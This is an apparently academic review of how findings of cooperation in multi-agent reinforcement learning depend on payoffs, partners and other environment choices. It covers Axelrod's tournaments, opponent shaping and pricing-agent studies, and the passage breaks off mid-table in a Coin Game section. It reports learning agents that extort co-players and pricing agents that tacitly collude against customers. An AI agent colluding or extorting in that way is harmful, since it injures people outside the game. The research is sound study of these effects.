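# How far findings of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning depend on the environment

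## Cooperation, social dilemmas and what an experiment can show

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared setting. Researchers use it to build teams of agents for games and robotics, and also to study social behavior. In these studies, they put self-interested learners into a game with some conflict of interest and watch whether the learners come to share, take turns, retaliate or signal to one another. Many papers report that they do. Most of these papers use small games that the researchers designed themselves, which makes it hard to tell how much of the behavior is due to the agents and how much to the game.

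### How agents learn together

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The environment is everything outside the learning agent: the rules, the payoffs, the map, what the agent can see, the length of an episode (one play-through) and the other players.

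Counting the other players as part of the environment matches how many of these agents learn. An independent learner maximizes its own reward and treats its co-players as one more feature of the world. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents this way and described the arrangement as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how another is learning. Because the co-players are also learning, each agent's environment changes during training, and the behavior it learns is a response to the particular partners it trained with.

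The usual formal model is a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions change a shared state and give each player a reward at each step. A matrix game is a simpler version with one choice per player and a table of payoffs. If all players receive the same reward, they form a team. If one side's gain is the other's loss, they are pure rivals. Everything in between is "mixed-motive", which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with football. If players are paid a bonus for each goal they score, one may shoot when a pass would be better for the team. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player's interest runs against the team's, which makes the match a social dilemma.

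Researchers keep the games small partly because learning is slow. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in a simple apple-collecting game. A small game also lets a researcher change one number and run everything again, and researchers can draw on decades of theory about matrix games. But small games are less realistic. Du and colleagues write that most benchmarks for cooperation, especially mixed-motive ones, are toy environments such as grid worlds, and that there is little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness in them.

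### Four payoffs, greed and fear

The standard model of a social dilemma has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo and colleagues, following Macy and Flache, count the game as a social dilemma when all four of these conditions hold:

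1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, uses the words in this sense only and sets aside any reference to feelings. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear is what a player saves by defecting when the partner defects too. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the average gain from defecting instead of cooperating is

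p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

So greed weighs more when the partner is likely to cooperate, and fear weighs more when it isn't. Changing two payoffs, one after the other, is enough to turn a dilemma into no dilemma at all:

| T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Average gain from defecting | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2p | Stag Hunt |
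| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Harmony Game |

In the first row, defecting is one point better whatever the partner does, but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Raising R to 5 removes the greed. The game is then a Stag Hunt, where the difficulty is trusting the partner, and a player should cooperate if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to do the same. Raising S to 2 as well removes the fear, and cooperating is now one point better whatever the partner does. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* calls this kind of game a Harmony Game. Its only strict equilibrium (an outcome where any player would do worse by changing only its own choice) is joint cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) identifies the fourth combination, greed without fear, as the game of Chicken, using a version of the conditions that also covers players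 with unequal payoffs.

If a researcher trains a pair of agents in each of the three games and every pair always cooperates, the three records of play are identical. In the Harmony Game, the record shows only that the agents learned to collect reward. In the Stag Hunt, it also shows that they settled on the better of two stable outcomes. Only in the Prisoner's Dilemma did each agent face a temptation to defect regardless of what its partner did, and even there the record doesn't show why the agents cooperated. They might meet repeatedly and punish defection, or they might have failed to learn that defecting earns more reward.

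Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, ran something close to this comparison. They simulated natural selection among ten ready-made strategies in populations of 100 players who met for repeated rounds. Cooperation rates were 0.80 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.81 in Snowdrift (another name for Chicken), 0.85 in the Stag Hunt and 0.89 in the Harmony Game. These rates hardly distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the strongest temptation to defect, from the Harmony Game, which has none. Yet the largest group in the Harmony Game (44.5%) cooperated unconditionally, while the largest group in the Prisoner's Dilemma (19.8%) cooperated until a partner had defected twice in a row. Because the researchers supplied the strategies, this is weak evidence about what learning agents would discover, but it does show that similar cooperation rates can come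 from quite different mixes of strategies.

With only four payoffs, anyone can check which game the agents are playing. This is harder in games played over many steps, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy and researchers have to estimate the payoffs by playing policies against each other. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this for a game called Externality Mushrooms. They found that even a selfish agent does better by making the choice that benefits the group, although the game's rewards appear to set private gain against the common good.

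### What the designer chooses

Payoffs are the designer's most visible choice, but at least six others can also change what the agents learn.

- Payoffs. These need not be equal: in one test in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), two of five agents value an apple at 2 and the other three at 1.
- Resource supply, meaning how fast food regrows and whether the players can exhaust it. In the Harvest game of *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), a spot with no apples nearby never regrows one, while a spot with three or more nearby regrows one with probability 0.1 per step.
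- Observations. An agent may see the whole map or, as in some runs of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a 15×15 window around itself. It may or may not see what the others earn, and it can't respond to what it can't see.
- The action set. For its own method, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* disables an action that fines other players and uses one that offers them incentives.
- Episode length. If the harm from overharvesting arrives after the episode ends, overharvesting costs the agents nothing.
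- The number of players. In Commons Harvest, a game of shared apple patches, Willis and colleagues found good collective results in all five training runs with two to four agents, and collapse with five to seven.
- Co-players, who may be copies of the agent, separate learners, fixed programs or people.

A game's name specifies few of the environment's settings. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. The three-agent version in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* has a 10×10 map, episodes of 50 steps and an apple respawn probability of 0.3. The ten-agent version has a 48×18 map, 100 steps and a probability of 0.05. Willis and colleagues used seven agents and 2,000 steps. A finding about cooperation in Clean Up might hold in all of these versions or in just one.

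There is nothing wrong with choosing settings, and an experiment can't do without them. The trouble starts when the conclusion leaves them out.

### Three claims and how they inflate

A report that agents cooperated can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the behavior occurred, for example that these agents left enough apples in this game for the supply to regrow. Records from enough independent training runs can establish this. A stronger claim is that the behavior occurred for a stated reason, such as reciprocity, which means that an agent makes its own cooperation depend on how the other player has behaved. Testing this claim needs an intervention, such as swapping in a partner who defects to see whether the agent stops cooperating. The strongest claim is that the behavior will occur elsewhere, with new partners or under new rules, and testing it needs a trial outside the training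 conditions.

A claim is inflated if the evidence offered for it supports only an earlier claim in this sequence. An inflated claim may still be true.

In their introduction, Li and colleagues describe strategies that remember two rounds as "a general attractor of evolutionary dynamics in noisy iterated social dilemmas". They tested only three of the 65,536 possible strategies of this kind, and in Snowdrift the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, which uses no memory. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that the role of these strategies depends on the game and that untested ones might do better.

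It is hard to tell why agents cooperate, even when they all share one reward and have no motive to defect. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Certifying cooperation* that a high team score mixes individual skill, habits that work only with copies of oneself, and real reliance on a teammate. They separated these in a grid world where agents must reach exits past lethal laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own color for a teammate by standing in it. They translated each layout into a logical formula to prove whether a team could finish it without such help within a set number of steps. On unseen layouts where help was optional, whole teams succeeded at rates of up to 0.788. Where every solution required help, the rate never exceeded 0.004, yet the average share of agents reaching an exit was as high as 0.294. The agents earned reward for individual exits, so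 the score rose even though almost no team completed the task.

Behavior can also carry over to new environments but not to new partners, so a claim that it generalizes is incomplete without specifying to what. In a foraging game in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), every training method did well with familiar partners and goal locations. Agents trained with copies of themselves on fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Agents trained across many environments handled new locations but did worse with a new partner, apparently because they had formed conventions, arbitrary patterns of coordination that work only with partners who share them. Only a method that varied both partners and environments handled both changes. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) makes the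 same distinction in its tests of language-model agents, with one axis for the rules and another for the co-players.

Researchers often hedge these steps. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, write that their results "suggest" that training against diverse co-players offers "a scalable path to learning cooperative behaviors". Scalability is a claim about other settings, so it has to be tested in them. Melting Pot is a suite of games for testing agents among unfamiliar players. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the suite's problems "seem to require agents that understand trust, generosity, and forgiveness". A good score is evidence that an agent did well among those players. The word "seem" is important because the score is much weaker evidence that the agent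 did well by understanding trust.

Researchers call a behavior emergent when agents learn it although nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. In the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, an agent can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but agents still learned to fire often when apples were scarce, because removing a rival leaves more apples to collect. That aggression is emergent, but it also depends on the apple supply, which the researchers varied on purpose. The fact that a behavior is emergent is therefore no reason to expect it on another map.

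### Where transfer matters for safety

An inflated claim does little harm for many game results, but it matters more for a few behaviors that people would want to rely on once agents act outside the laboratory. One is restraint in using shared resources, so that agents don't exhaust them. Another is keeping agreements even when an agent would gain by breaking them. A third is honest signalling, which means that an agent's messages match what it has observed or is about to do.

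Not colluding against outsiders also belongs here, and it is an awkward case because collusion is itself a form of cooperation. Two pricing agents that reciprocate each other's high prices are cooperating well, at the customers' expense. The sum of all players' rewards, the usual measure of social welfare in these experiments, would be high because the customers aren't players. Evidence that agents avoid collusion therefore has to show that they stop cooperating when it would harm people outside the game.

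All four need to carry over because a deployed agent will meet partners it never trained with, under rules that other people set and change. Du and colleagues note that such an agent has to reciprocate with like-minded strangers, resist exploitation by others and judge who will stick to an agreement. The payoffs may be the only reason an agent learns restraint in a game like the one in the third row of the table. If R falls back to 3 and S to 0, the same self-interested learner has a reason to defect. Such a failure can do more harm in a real fishery, where overfishing may leave no fish to rebuild the stock, than on a new benchmark map, where it only lowers the score.

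## Reciprocity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Reciprocity can't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but if the same two players meet many times, it may earn each of them more than defecting does. Researchers have used this repeated version, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, to study reciprocity for decades. The game is simple enough that, before any agent starts learning, one can calculate how much the designer's choice of numbers, such as the payoffs, favors cooperation.

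### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for playing the game, and 14 entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, won with the most points in total. Axelrod published an analysis and ran a second tournament with 63 programs, this time without telling entrants how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (it never defects first), retaliatory, forgiving and clear, and offered the result as advice on how to play well.

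Tit-for-tat's win depended a good deal on the other entrants. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed the scores from the first tournament. The eight nice programs all scored about 600 points against one another. The differences in their totals came mostly from their games against two programs that were not nice, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against each kingmaker, and no other nice program did that well against both. Rapoport and colleagues then divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the three group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while another nice program won 30%. When only the eight nice programs played each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

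The same researchers also ranked the programs by matches won instead of points. Tit-for-tat came last, because it can never outscore its partner. This objection seems weaker, since counting wins makes the game purely competitive and removes the reason to cooperate. The ranking does show, though, that calling a program "effective" had no meaning until Axelrod chose a measure.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have made another strategy famous. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field was especially favorable to tit-for-tat, which is hard to beat as long as the original entries make up most of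 the field. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports 50,000 runs of a tournament with a different field of 176 strategies, and tit-for-tat won none of them.

Axelrod's tournaments tested strategies that people had written, rather than learning. But the tournaments led later researchers to hope that their learning agents would discover tit-for-tat.

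### When the threat of defection is enough

Whether reciprocity can benefit a player depends on the payoffs and on how much the players care about the future. A reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. One can also read γ as the chance that the game continues for another round.

Suppose a player's partner uses grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the player defects once and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round:

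R + γR + γ²R + … = R / (1 − γ).

A player who defects now gets T once. After that the partner never cooperates again, so the best the player can do is defect as well and collect P:

T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP / (1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − γ) ≥ T + γP / (1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and solving for γ gives

γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Permanent defection is the harshest punishment in the game, because a player can always secure at least P by defecting. So if γ is below this threshold, no reciprocal strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round.

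Players must be more patient for a milder punishment to sustain cooperation. Under win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov), a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both players use it, a defection leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if γ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

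| T | R | P | S | Lowest γ with permanent defection | Lowest γ with win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | none below 1 |
| 50 | 1 | −1 | −50 | 0.961 | none below 1 |

The first two games are both Prisoner's Dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points. They differ only in T, which is 4 in the first and 5 in the second. If γ is 0.4, reciprocity can sustain cooperation in the first game but not in the second. Raising T to 5 also rules out win-stay, lose-shift for every γ below 1. The third game comes from experiments with people that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965. They tried seven sets of payoffs, all of them Prisoner's Dilemmas, and cooperation ranged from 26.8% in this game to 77.4%.

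Axelrod's second tournament easily met the condition for reciprocity. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.997, well above the threshold of 1/2.

When both players know how many rounds a match has, they should defect in the last one, because there is no future cooperation to lose. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that cooperate in a game with a fixed number of rounds do so partly because they haven't learned to reason this way.

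### Why independent learners usually defect

A high enough γ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is stable at every γ, because cooperating with a partner who always defects only lowers an agent's payoff by P − S. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that repeated games of this kind typically have infinitely many equilibria. Some are far worse for everyone than others, so it matters which one learning agents reach.

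Two independent learners usually end up defecting against each other. At the start of training, each agent's moves are close to random and hardly depend on what its partner did. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting therefore earns an agent one more point in every round and does not reduce its later payoffs. As both agents learn to defect, rounds of mutual cooperation become rare, and neither gets much chance to learn that its partner might reciprocate.

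Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners 50 times with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. The agents averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 they would get from constant mutual defection. Cooperation can be sustained in that game if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, and the researchers set it to 0.96, so heavy discounting of future payoffs can't explain the failure to cooperate.

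*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can converge to win-stay, lose-shift. Q-learning is a simple method in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run value of each action in each situation.

### Shaping how a co-player learns

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule named LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. It was an early form of opponent shaping, in which an agent acts so as to influence how its co-player learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ would stay where it is. A LOLA agent expects the co-player to take a learning step first, and increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead. It assumes that this step is an ordinary one in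 the direction that improves the co-player's own return:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is the size of the step and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. Because the step depends on θ₁, the agent can differentiate through it. With a first-order approximation, its own update becomes

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is what an independent learner would use. The second multiplies two effects: how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes, and how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the co-player learns. The extra term pushes the agent toward policies that teach its co-player to behave in ways that benefit the agent. Tit-for-tat is such a policy, because a co-player that learns against it finds that cooperating pays.

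Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of constant cooperation, and Foerster and colleagues reported tit-for-tat play at a rate of 81%. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17 and the rate to 66%. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54, so each side had a reason to switch to LOLA.

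These results rest on strong assumptions about the co-player. A LOLA agent treats the co-player as an independent learner about to take one gradient step of a known size, and in the basic version it has direct access to the co-player's parameters. The game was also simple enough for the researchers to calculate returns exactly, because each policy consisted of just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They chose the high γ because cooperation needs a long horizon.

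LOLA's central assumption, that the opponent is an independent learner, is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant" because each agent learns as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in turn. The tit-for-tat result came from this kind of pairing, so the method's rationale does not adequately explain it. The result was also less secure than it looked, since Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained agents that learned to exploit LOLA agents. Reciprocity in this case depended on both agents using matching learning rules in a particular game, although Foerster and colleagues also reported it in a gridworld, the Coin Game.

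Lu and colleagues removed the need for access to the co-player's internal workings. Their agent plays a larger game in which each move is a whole episode of the original game, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error how the co-player's learning responds over many episodes. Against independent learners it discovered extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating the co-player's best reply while the extorter keeps the larger share. Two such agents learned to cooperate with each other, but only when training began entirely against independent learners and gradually shifted to other shaping agents.

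Meulemans and colleagues turned this idea into a more efficient learning rule. Their learning-aware agents remember many consecutive episodes and update their policies only at the end of the series, while naive co-players update after every batch of episodes played in parallel. Each action slightly changes the co-player's next update, which then affects all the parallel games. The rule therefore credits an action with later returns from the whole batch, whereas a standard method would count only those from the action's own game. It doesn't need the co-player's parameters or second derivatives. Agents trained this way cooperated in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in a harder game adapted from Melting Pot.

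The same work suggests why shaping leads to cooperation. An agent that meets naive learners learns to extort them, which at least pulls it away from constant defection. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. If this is right, the result depends on having naive learners in the training population, even though they are not the agents being studied.

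### A mixed pool of partners

Weis and colleagues tested that account in February 2026 with agents that have no special mechanism for shaping. The agents use a sequence model, a neural network that reads the whole history of the current game, so they can adapt to a partner during a game without changing the network's weights. Each game lasts 100 rounds. Half of an agent's games are against another learning agent, and half are against partners with fixed strategies, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating drawn uniformly at random. The researchers do not tell the agent which kind of partner it has.

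Agents trained on this mix learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms, one of them a standard method. When the researchers removed the mix, so that each agent trained only against another learner, the agents ended in mutual defection. This comparison is slightly confounded, because the change also removed some pretraining on games between random partners, which one of the two algorithms had started with. The agents also ended in mutual defection when the researchers kept the mix but told each agent who its partner was, apparently because the agents no longer needed to work out from a partner's behavior how to respond to it.

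Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time. They trained an agent only against the random partners, and it learned to find a good response to a new partner within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two extorters then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Such interventions can support a claim about why a behavior occurs, so this is one of the better-explained cases of learned cooperation.

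These results are weaker evidence that cooperation will occur elsewhere. They come from one game, and the fixed partners were drawn from a distribution that favors learning to cooperate. By symmetry, half of these partners are more likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation than after being exploited, so an agent meets many partners that reward cooperation to some degree. Partners that always defect would not reward it. The fixed length of the game also matters. Perfect reasoners who knew that both would stop after 100 rounds would defect throughout, and Weis and colleagues argue only that 100 rounds are enough for networks this small to act as if the game were endless. They hope the result will extend to foundation models, though language models that play the same dilemma in writing raise other problems.

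### Choosing partners is choosing the environment

Co-players are part of an agent's environment, so choosing training partners is part of designing that environment, and it can matter more than the payoffs. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of Q-learners with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a γ of 0.99, far above the threshold of 1/3. Agents paired at random learned to defect and kept defecting. When each agent could choose its partner after seeing everyone's last move, most were playing something like tit-for-tat after about 15,000 episodes.

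The agents learned to cooperate in stages. They all defected at first, then learned to choose partners who had just cooperated, and exploited them. Being chosen more often gave cooperators more games in which to earn rewards. Over time, the cooperators learned to retaliate against exploiters, so exploitation was no longer advantageous. The payoffs and the learning algorithm were the same in both conditions, so the difference in outcome comes from the matching rule.

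In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) also found that cooperation depends on who can meet whom. They placed 32 agents on a network and paired each with random neighbors. In densely connected networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Mutual defection was much less common in sparse networks, where an agent meets the same few neighbors repeatedly.

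In a second set of experiments, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners and varied whether they could recognize them. When agents saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30%. Defectors used the information to find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. When agents could see five or ten past moves as well as the partner's identity, cooperation recovered to above 50%. Identifying partners also reduced cooperation in the work of Weis and colleagues, although the reasons seem to differ. Anyone who deploys agents with names or account numbers lets them recognize each other, perhaps without realizing it.

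### A theory of when separate learners cooperate

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when cooperation is stable among agents that each learn from their own rewards. They use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma called the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. A pattern of play is stable under learning if, in every situation, the action it prescribes earns strictly more than the alternative.

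Two cooperative strategies can pass this test. Grim trigger passes if γ > c/b, which is again the threshold (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay, lose-shift passes if γ > c/(b − c). Grim trigger is fragile when γ is high and agents rarely explore, but win-stay, lose-shift survived exploration and was the strategy that simulated Q-learners reliably found.

Separate learners playing a fixed partner shouldn't be expected to keep using tit-for-tat, the strategy that made reciprocity famous. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. A player patient enough for reciprocity to work would do better to forgive, so learning leads away from tit-for-tat and toward unconditional cooperation.

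These conditions help explain the earlier failures. The independent learners that Foerster and colleagues studied had payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1. With those payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift, the sturdier of the two cooperative strategies, could not be stable because it would need a γ above 1. The payoffs in the partner-selection study correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, so win-stay, lose-shift needs only γ > 1/2. But those agents could not use the strategy, because it requires an agent to know its own last move and they saw only their partner's. This may not be the whole explanation, since the theory covers somewhat different learning methods, but it is a reason to doubt that independent learners defect by nature.

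Even when cooperation is stable, agents may not reach it, because constant defection is stable too. Geng and colleagues found that agents learn more erratically when they update their policies from small batches of experience, and that this sometimes knocks them out of mutual defection. In a Stag Hunt, the rate of such escapes falls exponentially as the batches grow. Batch size can therefore determine whether a paper reports cooperation.

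Two other results from this theory show that a high cooperation rate can arise without reciprocity. Even in a one-shot donation game, where there is no reciprocity, Q-learners can settle into cooperating most of the time if they start with optimistic estimates and explore with a probability below 1 − √(c/b). With b = 3 and c = 1, that means exploring in fewer than 42% of moves, and 5% is a common choice. Defecting would earn these agents more, but they don't try it often enough to learn this. Unconditional cooperation can also be stable, without either player keeping track of what the other did, if any defection makes the next round less valuable for both.

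### Sellers who meet a new rival

The most direct test of whether learned reciprocity carries over to a new partner comes from economics. Two sellers who repeatedly set prices face something close to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, because both profit from high prices but each is tempted to undercut the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners play such a game in 1,000 sessions per set of conditions, with each agent facing the same rival throughout a session until both policies stopped changing. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

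Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for one round. The rival cut its price too, and over the following rounds both sellers raised their prices again. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, which matters because economists distinguish collusion from prices that are high by mistake. They checked their results with three and four sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand. They warned that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds and that any conclusions were tentative.

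The sellers stopped colluding when they were paired with new rivals. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, took sellers from separate training runs, switched learning off and paired them with each other. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the market was the same and the new rival had been trained in the same way. Prices fell to the competitive level on average. When the new rival also had different costs, the index of collusive profit dropped by 72%. The sellers had adapted to the behavior of the one rival they trained with.

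Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test in October 2026 with 1,024 trained pairs of sellers. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers scored 0.669 with their training partner and 0.134 with a seller they had not trained with. Even sellers from different pairs that had settled on identical prices failed to keep prices high when matched with each other.

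They also looked for the punishment itself, and mostly did not find it:

- When they forced a seller to raise its price, which helps the rival, the rival responded with a price cut in 960 of 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut.
- In 89% of pairs, play returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so a return to high prices after a price cut is no sign of forgiveness.
- Against a scripted rival that would have cooperated until the first undercut, 77% of sellers undercut it within four rounds.
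- A one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had argued. But the best possible plan for deviating would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average.

None of these checks is conclusive on its own. A grim strategy may react to any departure from the usual price, including a rise, and few learning agents ever find the best possible deviation. In later work, Calvano's group classified this collusion as genuine, partly because it depends on the discount factor as the theory of reciprocity predicts. Still, the four findings together are more consistent with sellers that have learned to return to their usual prices than with sellers that have learned to punish, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after a smaller replication. The sellers' design allowed punishment, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write working punishment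 strategies into the same tables by hand. The collusion score also depended on the number of available prices, falling from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200 prices and the same amount of training.

Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion carry over to new rivals, at least for some cost levels, by letting each seller see only its own last price. A seller that can't see its rival's price has very little to reciprocate, so the high prices that transferred best came from the agents least able to respond to each other.

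All of these transfer tests used frozen policies. If the sellers keep learning after they meet, collusion returns, but only after tens of thousands of rounds or more at real prices, and Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms could afford this. Better learning methods may reduce the cost. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that sellers using neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learners in some runs, but they leave open whether these sellers learn responses that would also work with sellers they did not train with.

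## The Coin Game

The Coin Game keeps the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma but spreads cooperation over many moves, so a single step, such as moving left, is neither cooperative nor selfish. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed it in 2017, and it became a common second test for methods that had already produced cooperation in a matrix game.

### Rules and payoffs

Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid, usually three squares by three. The edges wrap around, so a player who leaves on one side comes back on the other. A player who steps on a coin of either color gets 1 point. If the coin has the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. A new coin then appears on a random square.

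A coin therefore adds 1 point to the players' combined score when its owner takes it, and subtracts 1 when the other player does. Suppose that one coin of each color appears, and that each player is equally likely to get a coin they both go for. If both players take only their own coins, each gets R = 1. If both go for every coin, each gets P = 0 on average. If one goes for every coin and the other takes only its own, the first gets T = 1.5 on average and the second gets S = −0.5. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed and fear of 0.5 each. The calculation ignores walking time, and on a real grid a player loses somewhat more by passing up a coin because of it.

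Lu and colleagues describe the game as similar to the iterated prisoner's dilemma but with "high dimensional dynamic states", meaning that an agent has to learn from a changing picture of the grid. Some broad claims depend on how the Coin Game differs from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) gave agents an extra internal reward for returning help or harm, and concluded that such agents can promote cooperation in "temporally extended social dilemmas". They tested the agents in both games, but cooperating takes more than one move only in the Coin Game.

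### Retaliating without a memory

The most detailed criticism of the game comes from Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), who used it in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* to compare three methods of opponent shaping. In each method, the trained agent plays a long series of episodes against an independent learner, which updates its policy after every episode. The agent could use memory of the current episode to punish the learner for taking its coins, and memory of earlier episodes to follow how the learner's policy is changing.

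Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, keeps both kinds of memory in one neural network, while Lu and colleagues' M-FOS divides them between two. The third method, the Good Shepherd (GS), has no memory and chooses each move from the current view of the grid. The table gives average points per episode in the Coin Game and in a larger game, IPD in the Matrix.

| Method | Coin Game: agent | Coin Game: partner | IPD in the Matrix: agent | IPD in the Matrix: partner |
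|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| GS (no memory) | 5.44 | −4.17 | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| Two independent learners | 0.47 | 0.26 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

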